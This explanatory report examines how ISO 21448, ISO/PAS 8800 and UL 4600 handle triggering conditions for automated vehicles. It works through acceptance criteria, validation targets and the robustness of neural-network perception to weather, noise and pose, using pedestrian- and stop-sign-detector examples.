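# Can triggering conditions be enumerated? Road-vehicle safety standards and the sensitivity of machine perception to weather, noise and pose

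## What is a triggering condition?

A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that makes an automated vehicle or driver-assistance system react unsafely even though nothing in it has broken. Examples may include a low sun behind a pedestrian or a type of road sign that is new to the software. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2022. Developers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions before a vehicle goes on sale, fix what they can, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

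### From sensor data to objects

Automated vehicles usually carry several kinds of sensor. A camera records a grid of pixels with colour and fine detail, but does not measure distance directly. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, each marking a spot where the light hit something. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It measures distance and speed well and works in fog, but its resolution is coarse.

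Software has to find the objects in the sensors' pixels and points. Today that software consists mostly of deep neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. For each object, the network outputs a class ("pedestrian"), a box that marks the object's position, and a score for how strongly the data support that answer. Further software drops candidates with low scores, merges the results of the different sensors and tracks each object over time. The planner uses the resulting list to choose the vehicle's path and speed.

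The list can be wrong in two basic ways. A missed detection omits a real object, while a false detection adds one that is not there or gives a real one the wrong class. Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the score threshold. A lower threshold catches more pedestrians but also produces more false detections. These can be dangerous too, since a car that brakes for a nonexistent object on a motorway may be hit from behind by a lorry.

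### Unsafe without a fault

The long-established ISO 26262 series deals with functional safety in road vehicles, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software bug. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), this older series assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it.

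That assumption fails for a system that has to make sense of its surroundings. A camera and its neural network can both work exactly as built and still not recognise a person pushing a bicycle hung with shopping bags. ISO 21448 covers this second kind of danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The causes ISO lists include a function's inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. ISO adds that these factors matter particularly in systems that use machine learning.

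The border is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. It also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes a similar distinction. In it, "functional safety" concerns malfunctions, while "operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without any system fault. Its examples of the latter include missed detections, fog and rain.

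### From the trigger to the harm

ISO 21448 contains a model of how such an accident happens, which ISO illustrates with an automated emergency braking system, one that brakes by itself when a collision seems imminent. While the car is travelling along a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes "at X g for Y seconds" (ISO leaves the figures as letters).

ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the road-sign example, the triggering condition is "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road ...", not the sign itself. The car has presumably passed thousands of signs without braking, so something about this encounter must have differed, perhaps the sign's position on a bend or the angle of the light on it. ISO does not specify the circumstance,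 so developers have to identify it for their own system, and this causes much of the difficulty with triggering conditions.

A circumstance can be a triggering condition only if the system has a weakness that the circumstance exposes. ISO calls this weakness a functional insufficiency and divides it into two types. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers wrote down. For example, if the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, the system cannot handle that sign properly. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the short range of a sensor. The emergency brake has a performance insufficiency, either low accuracy of perception or a misclassification by the algorithm.

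When the circumstance activates the weakness of a single element, such as the camera software, that element produces a wrong or inadequate output, called an output insufficiency. In our example, the software classifies a sign as a vehicle ahead. If the rest of the system acts on this output, the car brakes hard on an open road. This braking is the hazardous behaviour, which ISO always defines at the level of the whole vehicle. It causes harm only if another car is close behind and its driver reacts too late. ISO treats these conditions as contributing factors and the car's own behaviour as the source of the hazard.

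The chain can stop at any link. If the radar reports an empty lane and the system gives it enough weight, the camera's error goes no further. ISO calls the camera's weakness in this case a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning that it is dangerous only together with a weakness in another element, whereas a single-point insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour on its own. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a 2024 paper by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch, gives the hypothetical example of a new type of sign that orders drivers to stop. A network that never trained on similar signs fails to recognise it, and the vehicle may drive on. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the vehicle still stops.

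Abrecht and colleagues also explain that counting wrong outputs is not enough, because very different triggering conditions can produce the same missed pedestrian and each may need its own remedy.

All of this assumes that engineers can examine the elements separately, which is becoming less certain. In October 2026 Japan raised "end-to-end" systems with the United Nations group that writes rules for automated driving, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. In these systems a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, and there may be no list of objects in which engineers can find the error.

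### Potential conditions, and conditions in combination

ISO calls a circumstance a *potential* triggering condition until someone establishes that it can set off the hazardous reaction. Fog on a developer's checklist, for example, becomes a triggering condition once a test, an analysis or an accident shows that it makes the particular system misbehave. A circumstance is therefore a triggering condition only for a given system, and a software update can change its status in either direction.

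ISO's definition also explicitly allows for multiple conditions that together build up gradually until the vehicle behaves hazardously. For example, a pedestrian detector might work in rain, at dusk or on someone in a dark coat, but fail when all three occur together.

In one of ISO's examples, three things must coincide for harm to occur. A highway assistant steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, and a camera system monitors the driver's attention. A first triggering condition must send the car on a wrong trajectory, the driver must be inattentive at that moment, and a second triggering condition must stop the camera system from detecting the inattention. The second counts as a triggering condition because ISO's definition also covers a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse.

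A driver's inattention does not count as a triggering condition because it does not influence the car's trajectory and only prevents the driver from correcting it. But switching on a highway function in a city can directly lead the car to miss a stop sign, so ISO treats that misuse as a potential triggering condition.

### Four areas of scenarios

ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time, where each scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, the traffic and whatever else is present. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

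| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer has identified the scenario, and the vehicle copes. | The developer has identified the scenario and knows that the vehicle may behave hazardously in it. |
| **Unknown** | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has identified the scenario. | The vehicle would behave hazardously, and nobody has identified the scenario. |

The unknown hazardous scenarios in the bottom right-hand cell cause the most difficulty. Developers can redesign a system around a known hazardous scenario or forbid its use there, but they can do neither for a scenario that nobody has thought of. New ones also keep appearing. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which the compilers of many detector training sets did not foresee, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

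Developers can limit the problem by restricting the conditions in which the vehicle drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving automation system should function as specified, for instance motorways by day without snow. Within the ODD, some residual risk always remains after all the safety measures, and ISO 21448 defines two terms for judging it. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. ISO's example is a rate of one accident per so many kilometres, which the developer derives from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as a given number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour.

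ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The European Commission's regulation is more concrete and calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

### Corruption, severity and sensitivity

Researchers who test perception software take their vocabulary from machine learning, not car engineering. They use "corruption" to mean a non-malicious change to sensor data, such as fog, blur or the grainy noise of a photograph taken in the dark. Corruptions may occur naturally, or an experimenter may add them.

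To test how fog affects a detector, an experimenter adds artificial fog to clear pictures of a street in steps, often five, from a light haze to a thick bank. The step is the corruption's *severity*. A detector's *corruption sensitivity* is how much its errors change when the input is corrupted. Suppose that a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians in the clear pictures, 14 at severity 1 and 45 at severity 5. A second detector that misses 20 in the clear pictures and 25 at severity 5 is less sensitive to fog, although it misses more pedestrians when there is none.

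ISO uses "severity" differently, to mean how bad a harm is, and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. An object's pose, meaning how it stands, lies or faces the sensor, is not a corruption, because when a pedestrian bends down to tie a shoelace, for example, the scene itself changes and the camera records it accurately.

The two vocabularies overlap in the middle of ISO's chain, where one element gives a wrong output, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in artificial fog. Whether fog of that density is a triggering condition depends on what the vehicle then does.

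### Three voluntary documents

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), replaced a provisional version from 2019, ISO/PAS 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO also publishes ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit standards body in the United States, first published UL 4600, on the evaluation of autonomous products, in 2020. UL 4600 is about the safety case, which the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

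All three documents are voluntary, though a carmaker can require its suppliers by contract to follow them. Legislators can make a standard mandatory by referring to it in a law, but in the rules for automated driving they have done so only on peripheral points.

The EU's 2022 regulation requires the people who assess a manufacturer's safety concept to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, the provisional version of ISO 21448, which ISO had replaced five weeks before the Commission signed the regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated valet parking, leaves this clause unchanged. The clause does not mention ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600. The manufacturer must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, but the Commission does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis.

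The United Nations' world forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

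Both texts are more like UL 4600 than a traditional crash test. According to the session reports with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

In the discussion of that guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposal to confirm two Chinese national standards as references for implementation. One of them, GB/T 43267, has the same title as ISO 21448, and both are also voluntary in China. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, but a reference in it would not make compliance with ISO 21448 a condition of approval.

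The EU regulation also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that the vehicle remains safely controlled in untested environmental conditions that may occur within its ODD. An engineer can describe an intersection by its lanes, lights, weather and road users, and list conditions from that description. But the neural network receives pixels, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that the possible combinations at that level are practically infinite. If small changes in weather, noise or pose can make such a network fail erratically, can developers list in advance the conditions under which a vehicle may behave hazardously? If they cannot, can statistical testing and monitoring on the road cover the conditions missing from the list?

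## What does ISO 21448 require developers to do about triggering conditions?

ISO 21448 sets out a process that each developer applies, clause by clause, to its own system. It does not list conditions that every vehicle must withstand.

ISO sells the standard for 227 Swiss francs and publishes little more than its introduction, definitions and list of clauses for free. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), by Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, is the best public account of the other clauses. The withdrawn 2019 version, ISO/PAS 21448, has the same sequence of clauses from 5 to 12 and explains each step in more detail, though ISO revised the text for 2022.

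For example, a self-driving car in a city might use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The network might miss some of them in rain at dusk without the developer knowing this yet.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Under clause 5, the developer describes what the car should do, how its sensors and software work, and which limits the engineers already know about. Clause 6 then deals with the car's behaviour and its consequences, whatever the cause. According to Betschinske and colleagues, developers can set a hazardous behaviour aside only if it causes no harm or if the people involved can generally control each resulting hazard. Failing to brake for a person in the road meets neither condition. The clause 6 analysis also extends beyond the ODD, so the developer cannot skip rain just because the car is not meant to drive in it.

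Clause 6.5 requires an acceptance criterion for the risk that remains. ISO lists several principles for choosing one:

- *As low as reasonably practicable*: developers keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost too much for what it achieves.
- *Globally at least as good* (known by its French abbreviation GAMAB): the new system's overall risk is no higher than that of comparable existing systems.
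- *Positive risk balance*: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- *Minimal endogenous mortality*: the system does not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

In the 2019 text, ISO explains that under GAMAB a developer can release a system even if the risk from one hazard has risen, provided that other risks have fallen enough to compensate. A car could therefore hit more pedestrians in rain at dusk than human drivers do, if it avoided enough collisions in other conditions. Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, suggest a minimum safety level for each hazard to prevent this. Their report for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, applies the 2019 text to a generic "highway chauffeur", a system that drives on highways and can ask the driver to take over.

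### From acceptance criterion to validation target

An acceptance criterion defines how safe the vehicle must be, while a validation target is the result it must achieve to pass a test. ISO illustrates how to get from one to the other with the example of an automated emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason.

As Betschinske and colleagues explain, the example starts from the rule that mistaken braking must not be more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The developer divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year. If drivers in some country cover 500 billion km and have 250,000 such collisions, the result is one collision per 2 million km. ISO suggests using a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions, which makes the criterion stricter. The developer can also add a safety factor,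 and a factor of 2 would allow at most one mistaken intervention in 4 million km.

A statistical calculation then converts this rate into a distance that test vehicles have to drive. It assumes that the wrong interventions are independent and occur at a constant average rate. Other tests need other targets, such as one hazardous behaviour of a certain severity in a set number of parking manoeuvres (ISO, 2022). One criterion may also need several targets.

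For the pedestrian detector, the developer could start from the number of pedestrians that human drivers hit per kilometre, but accident statistics are too coarse to isolate a triggering condition such as heavy rain. Becker and colleagues give a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on US highways, but they point out that crash records do not distinguish light rain from heavy rain. The data also quickly become sparse when an analyst combines several variables.

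Developers can divide the overall criterion among classes of scenarios and give each class its own target, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. The rarity of rain at dusk does not by itself justify a loose target, because pedestrians may step out more often in those conditions. If a pedestrian steps out once in 100 km and 1% of driving takes place in rain at dusk, multiplication gives one such encounter in 10,000 km, but the encounters are more frequent if many people walk home from work at dusk. ISO requires developers to account for this dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

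The detector itself also needs a target, such as finding a given share of pedestrians. ISO calls this a "performance target" but doesn't define the term, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026). The paper's review of earlier work found no study of whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. A detector that meets its target on a clear afternoon may miss it in rain at dusk.

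Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, find a more basic problem. ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion in terms of risk, and risk in terms of harm to people, but it also applies acceptance criteria to hazardous events and to hazardous behaviour, which it doesn't define. A developer could therefore limit either the number of injured pedestrians or the number of times the car fails to brake, which are very different numbers.

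### Searching for conditions and judging the response

Clause 7 covers the search for triggering conditions. In the standard's introduction, ISO names a "lack of robustness" to "sensor input variations" as a cause of hazardous behaviour that is particularly relevant to machine learning, but does not specify how large a variation a system should tolerate.

Clause 7.3 covers planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. In the 2019 text, ISO describes two ways to search for triggering conditions. Engineers can start from a known limit, such as the camera's poor contrast in low light, and ask which scenarios would expose it. They can also start from categories of surroundings, such as weather, glare and road layout, and ask how each affects the system. ISO's examples include a rising sun in front of the camera and a heavy woollen coat that affects ultrasonic sensors.

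In one such search, Becker and colleagues identified 81 potential triggering events for the highway chauffeur, 59 from limits of the system and 22 from the driver's side. Ten concern the camera, including that it may perform worse in conditions that reduce visibility, "such as weather or low lighting". That entry covers our pedestrian in rain at dusk, but it doesn't specify how heavy the rain or how dark the street should be in a test. Becker and colleagues note that the 2019 text contains no guidance on how specific an entry should be. They ran no tests or simulations to confirm any of the 81 events.

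According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 21448 contains general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. For example, if the specification omits the requirement that the detector recognise people under umbrellas, studying the camera's limits may not reveal the omission.

Under clause 7.4, the developer judges how the system responds to each condition. In the 2019 text, the response is acceptable if the probability of a hazardous event is below the target and there is no scenario in which a particular vehicle fails systematically. In ISO's example of a systematic failure, a structure makes the emergency brake intervene too hard every time. The average risk across a fleet could be very low while a commuter who passes that structure every day is in danger. A car that misses pedestrians at one badly lit crossing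 whenever it rains in the evening would also fail the second requirement, however rare such misses are overall.

For systems that can hand control back to a driver, Becker and colleagues suggest a formula:

F ≥ P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4]

F is the highest acceptable probability of an accident, and P1 is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires the driver to take over. P2 is the probability that the system does not detect its own error. P3 is the probability that the driver fails to prevent the accident without a warning, and P4 is the probability that the driver fails to prevent it with one.

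Suppose the event occurs once in 100,000 km, and the driver fails in 90% of cases without a warning and in 10% with one. An accident then happens once in 200,000 km if the system detects half of its errors, and about once in 111,000 km if it detects none. P2 may be high for a missed pedestrian, because a detector that reports nothing may not trigger a warning.

Becker and colleagues add that data for the four probabilities are not readily available and that the formula assumes the probabilities are independent. Rain at dusk probably violates this assumption, since it reduces visibility for both the driver and the camera.

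### Changing or restricting the function

If the response is not acceptable, clause 8 requires a change. The developer might add a sensor that works better in the dark or train the network on more pictures of wet evenings. The developer could also restrict the function, for example by making the car drive more slowly in rain at dusk or by excluding such conditions from its ODD. In an example from the 2019 text, the afternoon sun blinds a camera, and the system continues with reduced authority using radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system asks the driver to take over.

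A restriction works only if the vehicle can recognise the condition. A car can measure rain and daylight, so it can slow down when it is raining or dark. But if the detector fails only in some combination of rain, street lighting and clothing that nobody has identified, developers cannot program the car to recognise it.

After each change the developer updates the specification and the process starts again, because a remedy can create new weaknesses.

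### Separate arguments for known and unknown scenarios

When no further change seems necessary, the developer plans the tests under clause 9 and must justify the methods chosen. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the methods must provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", including known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2019 text lists 14 ways of deriving tests, including boundary values, field experience and "error guessing". It also recommends retesting every release with any triggering event that has produced potentially hazardous behaviour.

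ISO treats the evidence for the two kinds of scenario separately:

| | Known hazardous scenarios (clause 10) | Unknown hazardous scenarios (clause 11) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must show** | The vehicle and its parts behave as expected, and the remaining risk is acceptable. | The risk from scenarios that nobody has identified is acceptable. |
| **Example of a target in the 2019 text** | Tests cover every event on the list. | Data support, with statistical confidence, the claim that the risk is not unreasonable. |
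| **Typical evidence** | Sensor tests in different weather and light, injected faulty inputs, selected scenarios in simulation or on a track | Long drives, fleet tests, randomised inputs, comparison with existing systems |
| **The pedestrian detector** | Dummies cross a test track under sprinklers at dusk. | Test cars drive through ordinary traffic for months and record every missed pedestrian. |

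A system can pass clause 10 with some known triggering conditions remaining. In an example from the 2019 text, the radar of an emergency brake mistakes manhole covers and drinks cans for obstacles. The developer limits the braking force and tests the known cases, and only a moving can remains a problem. The developer accepts this risk on the assumption that a can rarely moves in front of a car. This may be reasonable for cans, but it depends on knowing how often the condition occurs.

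The 2019 text lists 12 methods for unknown scenarios, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 in ISO 21448. The methods differ in how well they can reveal new situations. A long drive can produce a situation that no engineer has imagined, while a simulation of selected scenarios, also on the 2019 list, mostly contains what engineers chose to put in it. Noise injection, in which testers degrade the sensor signal, is on the lists for both known and unknown scenarios, so a developer who follows them has at least some opportunity to discover sensitivity to small disturbances.

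In the 2019 text, ISO leaves developers to choose how long to test and to justify that choice. The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed generally regarded this as an unresolved gap. Becker and colleagues also warn that developers may have to restart this testing after fixing a problem, since the fix may have introduced others.

### The decision on release

Clause 12 covers the recommendation on release, which in the 2019 text can be acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Both forms of acceptance require evidence that the tests covered the specified uses and the identified triggering events, and that the vehicle can reach a safe state when necessary. The recommendation is acceptance if testing was also sufficient and revealed no unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If such behaviour did occur, the developer can still obtain conditional acceptance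 by showing that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise the recommendation is rejection.

One missed pedestrian on a wet evening during an endurance run would therefore not automatically stop the car's release, but the developer would have to explain why the miss is compatible with the acceptance criterion.

According to Putze and colleagues, Germany's ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires a state-of-the-art safety assessment and accepts compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient.

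### Does ISO treat the list as complete?

The 2019 text does not seem to require developers to list every triggering condition, though some passages could suggest that it does. For example, the specification should include "a list of all performance limitations and their countermeasures", but the text describes this list as growing with each round of analysis. The target for known events covers only "all known and relevant triggering events". For unknown hazardous scenarios, the aim is to reduce them as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort".

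The 2022 definitions are just as cautious. According to their notes, an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise describes the method as reducing the unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk is left. ASAM, an automotive standards body, says in *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary based on a committee draft, that it is impossible to run every scenario that may occur.

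Becker and colleagues reach the same conclusion from practice. They consider it unlikely that an analysis would capture all triggering events, particularly as the entries become more specific. To help engineers think of events, they compiled 210 variables that describe a driving scenario, which they call a subset. These variables form 21,945 pairs, not counting the different values each variable can take, such as how hard it is raining.

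Based on the 2019 text, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes two ways a scenario may be unknown. It may contain a factor that nobody has thought of, or it may combine familiar factors in a way that nobody has examined. For example, rain, dusk and dark coats can all be on the developer's list without anyone having tested them together.

### From "triggering events" to "triggering conditions"

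In 2019, ISO used the term "triggering event" and defined it as specific conditions that initiate a system reaction "possibly leading to a hazardous event". But the same document defined an event as something that occurs at a particular place and time, which doesn't describe a condition such as rain at dusk. The 2022 term, "triggering condition", fits such cases better, and its definition also covers conditions that build up gradually.

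ISO also separated causes from errors more clearly. Several of the 81 "triggering events" in the US report are software errors, such as an algorithm misjudging the edges of a lane. In the 2022 vocabulary, these would be output insufficiencies, and engineers would still have to find the circumstances that cause them.

Clause 6.5 was also changed. In 2019 it was titled "Specification of a validation target", and ISO gave a validation target as an example of an acceptance criterion. The 2022 clause covers only acceptance criteria, and developers derive the validation targets when they plan the tests. This makes it harder to pick a convenient test distance first and then call the result safe.

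ISO wrote the 2019 text mainly for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where the driver remains responsible. The 2022 standard applies to all levels up to full automation and adds clause 13, which covers what developers do after the vehicle goes on sale.

ISO is preparing a second edition. It registered the project on 14 October 2025 and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The new edition's published scope is the same as that of the 2022 edition, so it does not show whether the clauses on triggering conditions will change.

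## What do ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 ask for beyond ISO 21448?

Under ISO 21448, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle. A team that trains a neural network needs more specific requirements, such as how many stop signs the network may miss in given weather and which images it should learn from. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, helps developers set these requirements. UL 4600 covers the argument that the finished vehicle is safe enough to drive without a human.

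### Carrying the chain down to the network

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a vehicle. It leaves hazard analysis to those older standards. It also covers more than perception. For example, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

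For perception, the main addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a causal model of functional insufficiencies. In ISO 21448, a triggering condition activates a weakness in an element, and the element then produces a wrong output. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the causes of that weakness, with one subclause on the cause-and-effect chain and another on classes of root cause.

Suppose a detector misses stop signs in heavy rain. The rain is the triggering condition, and the network's poor performance on wet images is the insufficiency. The root cause might be that the training set contained few pictures of heavy rain, or that labellers overlooked signs in those pictures. Collecting more rain pictures will not help if the labels are wrong. An earlier model, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), includes two other causes: insufficient knowledge of the inputs the system will meet, and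 a shift between the training data and the data in operation.

Developers use the causal model to derive safety requirements for the AI system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the rules phase by phase and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. Each refined requirement must trace to a safety requirement, assumption or critical scenario from outside the AI system, or to a factor that may cause functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. For example, a requirement to detect stop signs in fog could trace to fog as a potential triggering condition.

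### From acceptable risk to a threshold

Hawkins takes the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle, then divides it by the number of signs the vehicle is likely to pass in that distance. The result is the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. If the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the vehicle passed 500 signs, it could miss one sign in 500.

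The camera captures many frames as the car approaches a stop sign, so the network can miss the sign in some of them. The system's architect works out how many detections the vehicle needs, and how early, from its speed and its braking on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at a requirement that the network detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and cap the error in a sign's position at 1.2 metres.

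Hawkins then converts all three requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common measure combines the share of real signs the network finds, the share of its detections that are correct, and how well its boxes fit. The developer has to justify that a network with this score also meets the three requirements, because a good result on one part of the score can compensate for a bad result on another.

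Averages over frames have a similar problem. Suppose a test drive passes 100 signs and the camera takes 50 frames of each. A network that fails to detect the sign in two or three frames of every 50 has a detection rate of about 95% and is probably harmless. A network that never detects five of the signs also has a rate of 95%, but the car drives through five junctions without stopping. The developer therefore also needs a figure for each sign, and Hawkins has the architect specify how many frames of detection each sign requires.

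Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm give a second example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Their component checks whether a car is still inside its ODD before the driver may take both hands off the wheel. They require its accuracy to fall by less than 1% when the camera image is blurred or noisy, when rain or fog is light to moderate, or when the satellite position is up to 5 metres off. It must also be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

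These last two limits are very different if every computation is counted separately. The component computes its result at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours, so an error rate of 1% would allow 1,800 false results. The stricter limit only makes sense if the engineers count a whole episode as one error, so a threshold must also define what counts as one error. After testing, the engineers would compare the measured risk with a target for the vehicle, for example one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the thresholds if the risk was too high.

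Both examples depend on someone having already set a limit for the vehicle that engineers can translate into error rates. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 takes this translation for granted, but no such translation exists for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Hawkins's example doesn't resolve this, because the number of permissible misses comes from a separate analysis and Hawkins gives no figure.

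### In which conditions must the threshold hold?

A network that scores 0.90 on clear days may do much worse in the rain, so Hawkins adds a robustness requirement. The score must hold over a list of conditions, which Hawkins calls simplified:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
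| Share of the sign obscured | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

This short list produces 1,728 combinations. Hawkins requires data for each viable combination, and the data should cover every class of sign. With the 43 classes in the original dataset, that could mean up to 74,304 cells to fill from about 52,000 images. Many combinations, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not be viable, but the developer has to decide which to drop.

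The list covers weather but not sensor noise or the sign's tilt. An earlier processing step is partly responsible for handling noise. It can remove the noise or reject the image, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. Tilt and viewing angle vary as the car approaches, but the robustness requirement sets no range for them.

For testing, ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to methods from ISO 26262, including boundary values, error guessing and equivalence classes. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the tester expects the software to treat alike, so a few tests can represent them all. This works well for conventional software, where a programmer has usually written one rule for the whole class. "Medium rain" is not such a class for a neural network. If the network detects a sign in one picture of medium rain and misses it in a nearly identical one, passing a few tests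 gives little assurance about the other pictures.

Besides the single levels, Hawkins adds test images at the extremes and in difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Another test adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to find the point at which the network fails. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

### Components that work only part of the time

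The haze result is relevant to one of the most useful provisions of ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins reports that an AI system's developers must identify, and report to the developers of the surrounding system, cases where the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements or meets them only in a limited part of the input space (the range of inputs it may receive). The AI developers must also document known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect.

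The vehicle's developers could then take the positions of stop signs from a map, slow the car down in fog or, as Hawkins suggests, require the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes the exchange as iterative, with the results for the AI system feeding back into the vehicle's safety concept.

As with any restriction under ISO 21448, the car must be able to recognise the affected conditions, so the vehicle's developers would have to convert "haze above 0.5" into something measurable, such as visibility in metres. If the network also misses a few signs at low haze for no reason the team can identify, the team can report a failure rate but can't specify which conditions the vehicle should avoid.

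### What the data must contain

ISO/PAS 8800 also sets requirements for data, since a network learns its behaviour from examples. Developers have to define a lifecycle for each dataset, from gathering to maintenance, and analyse the dataset for insufficiencies that could lead to a safety requirement being violated. They must be able to trace dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements, and the lifecycle has to account for problems that appear after deployment.

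In Hawkins's example, the analysis shows too few images with heavy rain. The team fills the gap with synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. People check random samples of the AI-generated images. Making synthetic images is cheaper than waiting for bad weather, but if the training and test images contain similar artificial fog, the network may do better in the test than in real fog.

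A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces many nearly identical frames. If a developer assigns frames to the training and test sets at random, close copies of the same scene end up in both, so the network's test score overstates how well it will do on the road. This leak also conceals sensitivity to small changes, because the test pictures barely differ from the training pictures. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping all the frames from one drive or place in the same set.

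Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing but does not specify how to choose them, so the example does not show whether near copies could end up in both the internal test set and the remaining data. This is less of a risk in the final verification, because people who took no part in the development create its dataset.

An annex gives more advice on robustness but sets no binding requirements. In the August 2024 draft, it has headings on robust learning, data augmentation, distributional shift and inputs outside the training distribution.

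ISO/PAS 8800 gives no general figure for how robust a network must be. ISO explains that AI applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. Instead, the developer has to construct an assurance argument for each project.

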